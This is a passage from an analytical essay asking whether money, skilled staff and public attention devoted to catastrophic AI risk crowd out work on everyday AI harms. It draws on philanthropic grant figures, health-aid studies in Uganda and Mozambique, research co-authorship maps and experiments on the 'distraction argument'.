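The largest known grants for work on catastrophic AI risk come from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than the $336 million that Müller and Spielkamp complained about, which was the foundation's total spending on AI safety up to the time of their complaint.

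Individual grants have grown too. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be deceptive. Some of the total funds work that is broader than catastrophic risk. Epoch AI, which collects public data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years and will use part of it to study the economics of AI.

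Humanity AI is the nearest thing to a counterpart for everyday AI harms. This coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, pledged $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists its subjects as democracy, education, culture, work and security, which includes automated credit decisions. In May 2026 the coalition announced the first grants from its shared fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes $8 million for 12 organisations and another $10 million for an open call. DAIR, which objected to the pause letter in 2023, and the AI Now Institute, which works on accountability for AI's effects on workers, the climate and government, each received $500,000.

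If the coalition spends its pledge evenly, it will spend $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. This comparison is rough because some of Humanity AI's money will go to art and education rather than preventing harm. Much of the $500 million will also go through each foundation's ordinary grants rather than the shared fund, so the foundations may have spent some of it on similar work anyway.

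The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, funds both kinds of work. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over the following year, as Beaty (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. The foundation says the money will go to curing diseases, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience" and community programmes, so the billion can't be counted as either kind. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports grants of $40.5 million to 208 community organisations in December 2025, an average of about $195,000 each. The foundation then gave a second round of $9.5 million and promised $50 million more in 2026. These grants were unrestricted, so the groups could spend them on AI harms or on something else.

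Spending by governments and companies is harder to divide by type of risk. A public AI institute's mandate may range from biological weapons to fraud, and the same engineers may test for both. A company may train a model to refuse requests for nerve agent instructions and romance scams in the same training run. Even complete budgets would not show how much went to each danger unless someone recorded staff time by subject. Most bodies that enforce laws on discrimination, fraud and unsafe products are also publicly funded, so philanthropic totals are a poor measure of general AI safety capacity.

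In the health studies, ministries did not noticeably reduce their own spending when aid bypassed them, and Coefficient Giving likewise pays organisations outside government. A data protection authority is therefore unlikely to lose its budget because a foundation has paid for research on deceptive models. Governments are more likely to cut back where they and private donors pay for the same thing, as in the UK's Alignment Project. A treasury could decide that donors have alignment research covered and spend its own share elsewhere. If Dieleman's explanation applies here, the treasury would find it hard to move that money back if the donors later left.

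### Would the money have gone to everyday harms?

Most of the biggest funders don't seem to be choosing between catastrophic risk and everyday AI harms. Neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of its money, is among Humanity AI's ten founders. Coefficient Giving's other large causes are global health and farm animal welfare. If its AI safety grants displace other spending, they are more likely to displace malaria nets than audits of welfare-benefits algorithms.

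Global health programmes have not lost funding so far either. Coefficient Giving had set aside $175 million in 2026 for the global health programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that by July Coefficient Giving had raised its near-term commitment to $1 billion. The larger sum may cover a longer period. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, up by more than half from the year before, with over $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures.

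Both could grow partly because money does not currently limit the AI grants. Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post about its hiring, says that hiring one fewer person to assess grants usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. While that lasts, a new grant for alignment research need not reduce this year's other grants. But the donors' fortunes are finite, so money they spend on AI safety in 2026 can't go to another cause in 2030.

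Coefficient Giving pays for some work closer to everyday harms. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10 million to $30 million call for research and policy work on AI's risks and benefits for people in poorer countries. That is at most 3 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. The small share reflects its priorities, but it isn't evidence of displacement.

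The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case of a funder that has to choose, because it funds both AI resilience and community programmes from the same pledge. It only began making grants on this scale in the past year, so there is no earlier pattern of giving to show whether one is taking money from the other.

A proper test would need several years of grants from many funders, sorted by subject. Researchers could then ask whether a funder that gives unusually much to catastrophic risk in one year gives unusually little to everyday harms:

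everyday-harm grants = funder's usual level + change shared by all funders that year + b × catastrophic-risk grants

If b were −0.3, each extra dollar for catastrophic risk would go with 30 cents less for everyday harms. This test resembles the one Lordan and colleagues ran on countries and diseases, and it would have similar problems. A donor whose shares rise sharply may give more to everything, which would push b up and hide a real trade-off. Holding each donor's total fixed would remove that problem, but if a donor supports only these two causes, every extra dollar for one must then come from the other, and b would be −1 whatever the donor intended. The test would therefore have to include donors with other causes, such as global health, from which the money might have come instead.

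A more precise test would use the jump in Coefficient Giving's grants in 2026. Coefficient Giving says a main reason for moving quickly is the prospect of powerful AI within a few years, which has little to do with how much money groups working on fraud or discrimination need. Researchers could compare changes in income between such groups that had relied on Coefficient Giving or donors close to it and similar groups that never had. If the first set fell behind after 2025, that would be good evidence of displacement. There may be too few groups in the first set for this to work, which would suggest that the two causes draw on different donors.

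Funders can also affect one another. A foundation that sees Coefficient Giving spending a billion dollars on catastrophic risk may decide that the subject has enough money and fund work on everyday harms instead, such as violations of workers' rights. Or it may conclude that AI safety in general no longer needs its help, and leave the field.

The figures can't show whether funding for everyday AI harms fell while funding for catastrophic risk rose. There is no 2024 total to compare with Humanity AI's pledge, and pledges don't measure actual spending. The announcements of 2025 and 2026 all point to growth, but foundations publicise new programmes and seldom mention grants they let lapse, so funding could have fallen without any announcement showing it.

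## Do targeted programmes take skilled people from general work?

AI safety seems to have more money than trained people, judging by Coefficient Giving's shortage of staff to assess grants. When trained people are scarce, new money may at first do little more than move them between employers. The best evidence on what happens next comes from rural Uganda, where a charity began hiring health workers in randomly chosen villages.

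### A charity arrives in rural Uganda

Around 2009 the Ugandan government tried to recruit two volunteer health workers in every village. The volunteers visited homes with pregnant women or small children, gave advice and basic medicines, and sent serious cases to a clinic. A large international charity then set up almost the same service. Because the charity's service was not limited to one disease, its arrival shows the effect of competition for staff separately from any effect of targeting.

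Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda*, followed 127 villages. The government had found one volunteer in each of 73 villages and none in the other 54. In June 2010 the charity entered 66 of the 127 villages. One of the three economists had selected these at random as part of the charity's own evaluation. Surveyors visited households just before the charity arrived and again in December 2012. Because the selection was random, later differences between the 66 villages and the rest show the charity's effect.

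The government's volunteers were unpaid, while the charity's workers earned about $19 a month in commission on the soap, fortified oil and other goods they sold on their rounds, working 13 hours a week. The charity found a worker in nearly every village it entered, including those where the government had failed to find anyone.

The charity hired the government health worker in about half of the villages that had one. In the rest it hired somebody else, so the total number of health workers rose by about one for every two of these villages. Yet the share of households that received care from any health worker fell by 14 percentage points, from about 59 percent.

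More workers could mean less care because people who changed employer also changed how they spent their time. Surveys of the same charity's workers suggest that they gave only three to five hours a week to free health care and spent the rest mostly on selling. Government volunteers in similar districts gave about ten. On those figures, a village with one volunteer gets ten hours of care a week. If the charity hires her, the village gets about four hours. If it hires someone else instead, the village gets about 14. The average of the two cases is nine hours, slightly less than before the charity came. Deserranno and colleagues warn against taking these self-reported hours literally, but the hours do help explain how more workers could provide less care.

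The results for infants follow the same pattern. Each row of the table compares villages the charity entered with similar villages it did not enter.

| Before the charity came | Whom the charity hired | Households receiving care | Infant deaths per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government worker | A new worker | up 33 points | down 84 |
| One government worker | That worker | down 24 points | up 64 |
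| One government worker | A second person | up 7 points (possibly chance) | down 39 |

Only the first row is a randomised comparison. The set of villages the charity entered was chosen at random, but whom it hired there was not. The villages where it hired the government's worker were smaller, and infants there may have fared worse for some reason other than the hiring. Deserranno and colleagues adjusted for village size, wealth, nearby clinics and earlier infant deaths, but still call the comparison by hiring descriptive.

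The sizes of the effects on infant deaths are also hard to believe. In the study, villages with no health worker had 117 infant deaths per 1,000 births. A government worker is associated with 77 fewer deaths, and a second worker with another 39 fewer. That leaves about 1 death per 1,000 births in villages with both, in a country where the average was 66. Without the statistical adjustments, the fall in the first row shrinks from 84 to 29, which could be chance. The effects on who received care hardly change in the first two rows, but in the third a rise of 7 points becomes a fall of 3, and either could be chance. All three effects on infant deaths keep their direction without the adjustments, so their direction is easier to believe than their size.

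The charity may also have drawn people from outside health care. In villages with no government health worker, the share of households reporting that the local school had opened at all in the past week fell by 5 percentage points, from 89 percent, and the number of children attending fell by about a tenth. This was probably because the charity hired the teacher part-time, who was often one of the few educated people in the village. But the researchers had no data on teachers, and without the adjustments, the school closures could also be due to chance.

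The published version of *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity* (Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian, 2025) attributes the difference between good and bad outcomes to the supply of skilled people. The charity often hired the government's worker where skilled people were scarce, but where they were more plentiful it hired someone else and added to the care the government provided.

Skilled workers were extremely scarce in these villages. Even among the charity's own workers, only 24 percent had finished secondary school. The charity made the shortage worse because it had no list of the government's volunteers, and understaffed clinics did not replace those who left. A shared staff list might have prevented some of the harm. The supply of workers might also have grown in time, but the study could not test this because the charity entered the remaining villages after the second survey,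 leaving no villages without it for comparison.

### Doctors who changed employer

In Mozambique, many of the new jobs were in HIV programmes, and doctors took them. Sherr, Mussa and colleagues (2012), in *Brain Drain and Health Workforce Distortions in Mozambique*, traced 723 Mozambican doctors who qualified between 1980 and 2006. By July 2010, 181 had left the public health service. Of these, 68 had emigrated, but 113 still worked in Mozambique, 75 for non-governmental organisations and 24 for donor agencies. Health writers call such moves within a country "internal brain drain".

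About 41 of the 113 people who left the service had been senior managers, such as national programme directors or provincial chief medical officers. Doctors with public health training were 3.6 times as likely to have left as clinical specialists.

The timing suggests that AIDS money played a large part. Between May 2008 and July 2010, the number of doctors working in the country outside the public service rose from 74 to 113, and the number at organisations funded mainly by PEPFAR rose from 34 to 66. Some of those doctors may not have changed jobs, if PEPFAR became their employer's main funder during that period. Still, the public service lost 49 doctors in those 26 months, and only seven of them went abroad.

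That is about 23 doctors a year, compared with roughly 39 who qualified each year in the early 2000s. Mozambique could train enough doctors to replace those who left, but a new graduate can't run a province's health service. Some writers argue that internal brain drain does little damage, because doctors at charities still support the public system. Sherr and colleagues disagree, because a senior post often stays empty until somebody finds and trains a successor, who usually has less experience.

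*Vertical funding, non-governmental organizations, and health system strengthening* (Mussa, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews from 2008 with 41 managers in the same health service. All of them praised foreign aid, and one pointed out that the number of people on HIV treatment had grown from about 8,000 in 2005 to more than 100,000. But nearly all named the loss of staff as the worst effect of money for single diseases. One provincial director said the charities "steal almost all human resources we have".

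Training sometimes made this worse. One manager described colleagues whom a foreign partner had trained to monitor and evaluate programmes and then offered jobs. The interviewers spoke only to people who had stayed in the public service, perhaps with some resentment, and to nobody from the charities or donors. However, the records of doctors' careers support the managers' main complaint.

Pay explains much of the movement, and the gaps are too large for any ministry to close by managing its budget better. One manager earned no more than $300 and expected a charity to pay about $2,000 for a similar job. Mussa and colleagues cite a 2009 study which found that charity staff in Mozambique earned five to ten times as much as public staff of equal rank. Deserranno and colleagues cite figures from the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a financial assistant earned $87 a month from the government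 and $583 from an American charity. *Analysis of human resources for health strategies and policies in 5 countries* reports that charities in Burundi with money from the Global Fund paid two to three times the public rate.

A programme can also recruit people whom nobody else employs. In Lesotho, international charities brought retired nurses back as mentors in work to stop mothers passing HIV to their babies, so no clinic lost a nurse. The programme ran into difficulty when it began moving to the government, which paid the mentors less than the charities had.

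### Two groups of AI researchers who seldom work together

Programmes against catastrophic AI risk can take skilled people from work on everyday harms only if the two compete for the same people. Researchers have not counted how many people move between the two, but they have mapped who writes papers with whom.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) sorts 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics and mixed groups by keyword. The safety group covers much besides catastrophic risk, such as making models robust to unusual inputs. The safety and ethics groups are almost the same size, with 2,874 and 2,959 papers, and only 609 papers use keywords from both fields.

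They then linked authors who had written together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. About 83 percent of the links joined two safety authors or two ethics authors. A safety author could reach 17 percent of ethics authors within five links, compared with 21.5 percent if the labels had been assigned at random across the same network. By this measure, the divide between the two groups is real but not huge.

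Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the fields is fragile. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics authors, so losing a few of them would cut many chains. But when the safety and ethics labels were assigned at random, the same 1 percent still lay on 53 percent of the chains. Most of this concentration arises because a few people in AI write with many colleagues, whatever the subject.

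Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used keywords from both fields, which also fits badly with the picture of two closed camps. This half matters most for poaching because it would include both someone who worked on bias until 2022 and on deceptive models afterwards, and someone who had always worked on both. Roytburg and Miller pooled each author's papers from all six years, so their figures don't show who moved. Sorting each author's papers by date would show how many people had moved and in which direction.

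The two fields might compete for people who work on subjects they share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 31 percent of the few papers that seriously tried to join the fields dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10 percent of papers that kept to their own field. None of these joint papers dealt with making models resist attacks or errors, compared with 20 percent of the others. A programme on catastrophic risk is therefore more likely to want an ethics researcher who studies which values a model should follow than one who studies working conditions or facial recognition.

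Among established researchers, separation probably means little poaching but also little sharing of knowledge. If few people work across the divide, a new alignment laboratory will seldom hire from a group that studies discrimination, and what the laboratory's staff learn will seldom reach that group. In the Ugandan villages, by contrast, the charity and the government wanted the same person.

Co-authorship maps don't show a loss when a doctoral student who might have studied fairness chooses to study deceptive AI instead, because she had published nothing on fairness. They also miss most losses among people who enforce rules or handle complaints, since these people rarely publish at conferences.

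### Where AI researchers go

Companies have drawn far more AI researchers out of universities than any safety programme could. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to official employment records. Industry employed 48 percent of them in 2001 and 68 percent in 2019. After leaving universities permanently, researchers published 65 percent fewer papers a year and took out many more patents.

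The pay gap between industry and universities for top AI researchers is about as wide as the pay gaps in Mozambique. In 2021 the best-paid 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned $1.94 million a year, and the best-paid 1 percent in universities earned $392,000, both in 2015 dollars. Some academics stayed in universities but took outside work, much like the Ugandan teacher with a part-time health job. From about 2017, second jobs made up a growing share of AI academics' income.

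Two other studies describe the same movement. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu) used data on 150,000 computer scientists and found a large shift of AI talent to top technology firms between 2005 and 2020. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined moves between firms in 58 countries from 2010 to 2022. It found that a small set of leading firms attracted a growing share of the people who moved, although the firms at the centre changed often.

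These records end between 2019 and 2022, before most of the present boom, and none separates safety researchers from other researchers. But they show how large the competition from industry is. A university that has lost a specialist in algorithmic bias has probably lost her to a technology company rather than a charity working on extinction risk. An alignment grant large enough to keep a researcher at a university could even slow the loss to industry.

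Public bodies have to hire in the same market. The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up to study risks from the most advanced AI, has more than 100 technical staff from companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Some of its leaders previously led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. This suggests that the institute brought skilled people into government, but there seems to be no public count of how many came from other regulators.

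The institute's pay gives some reason to expect that a few did. Most offers in one group of technical jobs fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to an advert on ResumeGeni, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*. *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness London, UK*, an advert on IT Jobs Watch, splits the top figure into a base salary of £68,770 and a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The allowance more than doubles the salary, a gap about as large as the one in Burundi. The real difference between the institute and a regulator is probably smaller, because other parts of the British government can also pay extra for technical skills.

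Compared with AI companies, though, the institute is in the same position as the ministry. *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, an advert for a pay specialist at the AI Security Institute on a salary of £44,620, describes the institute's problems with pay, retention and competitiveness as complex and novel.

The institute's difficulties have had at least one benefit for other organisations. British civil servants normally get their jobs through open competition, which was too slow for specialists with several other offers. In 2024 the institute asked the Civil Service Commission, which oversees this rule, for help. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it allowed the institute's parent department more exceptions, in return for regular reports and the publication of senior appointments. The commission has since extended the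 approach to other organisations. A regulator that deals with fraud or discrimination could benefit if it is among them. But quicker hiring doesn't increase the total number of engineers, so some of the benefit to one public body may be a loss to another.

### Is AI talent scarce?

In Uganda, the effect depended on whether the charity could find a second person. In AI, the effect seems to differ between beginners and experienced people.

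Plenty of beginners want to enter AI safety research. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to the field with experienced mentors, had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026. Around 600 of them, or five for every place, reached the last stage of selection. Many of those it turned down were no doubt unsuited to the work, but with that many finalists the programme can expand without taking staff from other organisations.

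Many of the people MATS accepts were not yet in a career they could leave. In the winter of 2023–24, 48 percent of its fellows were still studying for a degree, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. The fellowship also recruits from well beyond computer science. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* invites technical researchers with no experience of machine learning, as well as policy staff from fields such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and nuclear policy.

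Still, *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* calls reducing risks from AI one of the world's most "talent-constrained" problems. This is consistent with rejecting about 95 percent of applicants if the shortage is of people who can lead a project or supervise others. Mali and Mozambique had the same shortage, where an experienced head nurse or provincial director was much harder to replace than a recent graduate. But the supply of experienced people can also grow. The winter 2023–24 fellowship had 20 mentors for 63 fellows, and recent rounds have had about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows. Some of the new mentors may have been beginners a few years earlier.

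It is harder to find out what trained fellows do next. In a voluntary 2025 survey, most of the former fellows who replied said they worked for AI safety organisations, but those who had left the field were less likely to answer. In an earlier survey, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, three said they were working or interning on AI capabilities. Two of them described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Neither survey shows what the fellows would have done otherwise. The programmes drew people away from work on everyday harms only if some fellows would have done that work, such as auditing welfare algorithms, instead of joining a bank or a software company.

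New funding seems to bring new people into AI safety, at least early in their careers. For senior roles, programmes more often have to hire people who already have demanding jobs, though most of them probably work at companies or universities rather than regulators. Fast growth in grants makes senior hiring harder, because experienced research directors take more than a year to train.

Some of the harm may fall outside AI, as it seems to have done in the Ugandan schools. A biosecurity specialist who moves to AI safety leaves a gap in epidemic prevention, and people who study AI won't look for it there. Professions such as biosecurity have many more people than a village school with one teacher, so one departure does less damage. But the specialists AI programmes most want are probably among the hardest to replace.

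The loss to general work also depends on how many people move back and how long they stay. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a programme hires 100 people, ten of them from groups that deal with everyday harms, and that each of the ten takes two years to replace. Those groups lose 20 years of work. If five of the 100 later join such groups and stay for four years each, the groups regain the 20 years, perhaps from people with better training. Funders could find out whether these moves cause a net loss of general work by asking the organisations they support where each recruit came from and where each leaver went, much as Sherr and colleagues did for Mozambique's doctors.

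The risk of damage is greatest where only a few people have the skills. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, so it can fill a shortage in London by taking staff from other countries. A data protection authority in a small or poor country may have two employees who understand AI systems, which is close to the situation of the Ugandan villages. If one of them took a job abroad, the authority would lose half its expertise.

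## Does attention to catastrophic AI risk reduce concern about everyday harms?

In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay about how societies judge risks, quotes this line and responds to it. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said much the same that year, as did Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument. It holds that attention is limited, that catastrophic AI risk takes up a large share of it, that this share would have gone to everyday AI harms without the warnings about catastrophe, and that people do less about a harm when it gets less attention.

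Any of these steps could fail. For example, if a story about extinction replaces one about football, work on AI bias loses no attention. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, complained that people on both sides asserted their view without looking at any evidence. He made a partial exception for *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a Noema essay by Blake Richards and three co-authors, which at least described how distraction might work. They argued that people take cues from one another about what to attend to, so attention gathers on a few subjects. But they feared losing attention to matters outside AI, such as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

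### Limited worry and limited attention

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when one worry grows, others shrink. Some support came from research, quoted in Grist (2010), which found that Californians became less likely to choose the environment as the most important policy issue when unemployment rose in their county. But that question allows only one answer, so someone who switches to unemployment may still worry about the environment as much as before.

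The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was showed no significant change. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. During lockdown, 55 percent thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33 percent thought COVID-19 was.

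Yet people talked about climate change much less. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of the UK tweets that Evensen and colleagues collected from the year before the pandemic, and in 0.064 percent of those from its first six months. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) reports an even steeper drop in the United States, where the typical daily share of Facebook links that mentioned climate change fell from 0.25 percent to 0.05 percent. The number of these links also fell, so extra posts about the virus don't fully explain the drop. Sharing briefly recovered in the autumn, during a record wildfire season.

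Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found the same split between attention and worry in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. The paper, which Weber co-wrote, is some of the best evidence against her hypothesis. The evidence is still mixed, however. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health and sleep, cites research in which worry about the climate fell during the pandemic or armed conflict.

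Under a rival theory, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls affect generalization, worry about one threat can spread to others. This spread seems more likely between two dangers from AI than between a virus and a warming climate, because someone who starts to distrust AI companies over extinction risk may also distrust them over privacy.

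The critics are therefore right that attention is limited, but that doesn't mean people stop caring about issues that are out of the news. Losing attention can still do harm, because a legislator who hears nothing from voters about deepfakes can't tell that they are worried.

### What people thought after reading about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect of warnings about existential risk from AI. They ran three online experiments, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people.

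In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's present dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Because this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants in the second experiment how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The third experiment used all three measures.

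The table shows the change in average ratings among people who read about extinction. The number in brackets is a p-value adjusted for the large number of hypotheses tested. A lower p-value makes it harder to attribute the result to chance, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
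| AI's capability to cause immediate risks (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, at least on the five-point scale. When the June participants also rated capability from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 and could have been due to chance. There is no comparable sign that the headlines reduced concern about present harms, and in February they seem to have increased it slightly.

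The only result that favours the critics is a fall in May of 0.42 points, on a ten-point scale, in how much people thought present harms would matter if they happened. It almost met the usual standard for statistical significance. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with a larger sample and found a small rise. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, and the June figures alone make a fall of more than about 0.2 unlikely. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is hard to reconcile with these results.

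In June, all the groups rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the two kinds of harm as about equal in impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems.

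Her caution is sensible, because the experiments differ from the situation the critics describe. Participants read five headlines once, while the warnings of 2023 went on for months. The table compares these participants with people who read nothing, whereas the critics fear that stories about extinction replace stories about bias. Participants could give the top score to both extinction and discrimination, while an editor has limited space for stories about either. The first two experiments also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI, which is closer to action, but the article concentrates on the ratings. The participants were ordinary members of the public, and nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on legislators or editors.

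### Did interest in everyday harms fall in 2023?

In December 2023, Grunewald looked at what happened outside experiments by comparing the months before and after the spring of that year, when the pause letter and the statement on extinction made news. He disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to people who focus on extinction.

He used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in extinction from AI affected interest in 14 other subjects, people and organisations, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. The other four effects were modest. Searches for the linguist Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League rose with interest in extinction, while searches for "AI ethics" and "copyright" fell. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual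 variation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 of a standard deviation and those for AI ethics by 0.1.

Grunewald rightly calls this evidence weak. His method assumes that nothing else pushed the two kinds of search up or down together, which can't be quite true. The term "copyright" covers far more than AI. Bender is a leading critic of the warnings about extinction, so some people probably searched for her because of that dispute and had no interest in biased algorithms.

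His other evidence supports the same conclusion. Well-known critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the warnings as before. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after an earlier grant of $1 million over three years. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been well under way before the spring.

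Grunewald also doubts the comparison with environmentalism made by defenders of the warnings, who like to say that nobody accuses climate change of distracting from dying birds. Hardly anyone cares about present environmental damage while dismissing the more speculative dangers of climate change, but many people take the equivalent view of AI. He thinks the real disagreement is over how large each risk is, and that arguing about distraction draws attention away from it.

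The comments under his post mostly praised it. Ryan Carey objected that some prominent critics have mainly political motives. They see AI as an instrument of oppression, he said, and a danger that could kill everyone equally doesn't fit that view. Another commenter replied that the same critics would support action against nuclear war or extreme climate change, which could also kill everyone. Neither disputed the figures. Daniel Friedrich wrote that he had looked into the question separately, with attention to the EU's AI Act, and reached the same conclusion.

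At least one prominent critic has since changed his mind. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, said in 2025 that he had been wrong about whether attention to catastrophic risk distracts from everyday harms, and that he had reached that view more than a year earlier.

### News, parliaments and polls

News outlets cover existential risk from AI less often than several everyday harms, which counts against the argument that it crowds them out. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles published by national news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to sort 16,312 articles about AI's negative effects into categories, with some articles falling into more than one. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 percent of these articles,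 compared with 13.6 percent for privacy, 13 percent for discrimination, and about a quarter for economic risks such as job losses.

These shares are approximate. Paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted. In a check of 1,060 summaries, the model put about 15 percent into a plainly wrong category. Counting articles also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item on page 20, and the average over almost three years could hide a few weeks in 2023 when extinction dominated. Still, the model would have had to miss a great many articles for extinction to overtake discrimination and privacy combined.

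Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1 percent of articles, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a follow-up, found that coverage of every kind of risk except privacy and security varied by country.

The best evidence on legislators' time comes from Chueri and Törnberg's *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which examined 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. A keyword search found mentions of AI in 1.06 percent of speeches in 2023 and 1.70 percent in early 2026. The share of those speeches about work rose from 18 to 33.8 percent.

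Multiplying these figures shows that speeches about AI and work roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2 percent to just under 0.6 percent. Other speeches about AI also rose, from about 0.9 percent to 1.1 percent. So speeches about AI and work did not displace other speeches about AI, as they would have if parliaments had a fixed amount of time for AI. But Chueri and Törnberg did not count speeches about extinction, so their data can't show whether everyday harms would have received more time if nobody had talked about extinction.

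Much of this extra attention had little to do with preventing harm. Of the responses speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55 percent were to promote or invest in AI and 22 percent were to regulate or restrict it. About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to workers, compared with about a third on the right. In these debates, enthusiasm for AI may well be a bigger obstacle to action on everyday harms than fear of extinction.

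Polls give little sign that worry about one AI risk reduces worry about others. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. In various polls, about 60 percent of people are also concerned about losing control of AI. That share has held steady while concern about job losses and deepfakes has grown in some polls. But when asked about the world's problems, people rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment. Catastrophic and everyday AI risks probably lose more attention to those problems than to each other.

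### Which warnings move people to act?

Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to press for rules against catastrophic AI risk, tested which messages might move people to act on their worries by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least persuasive.

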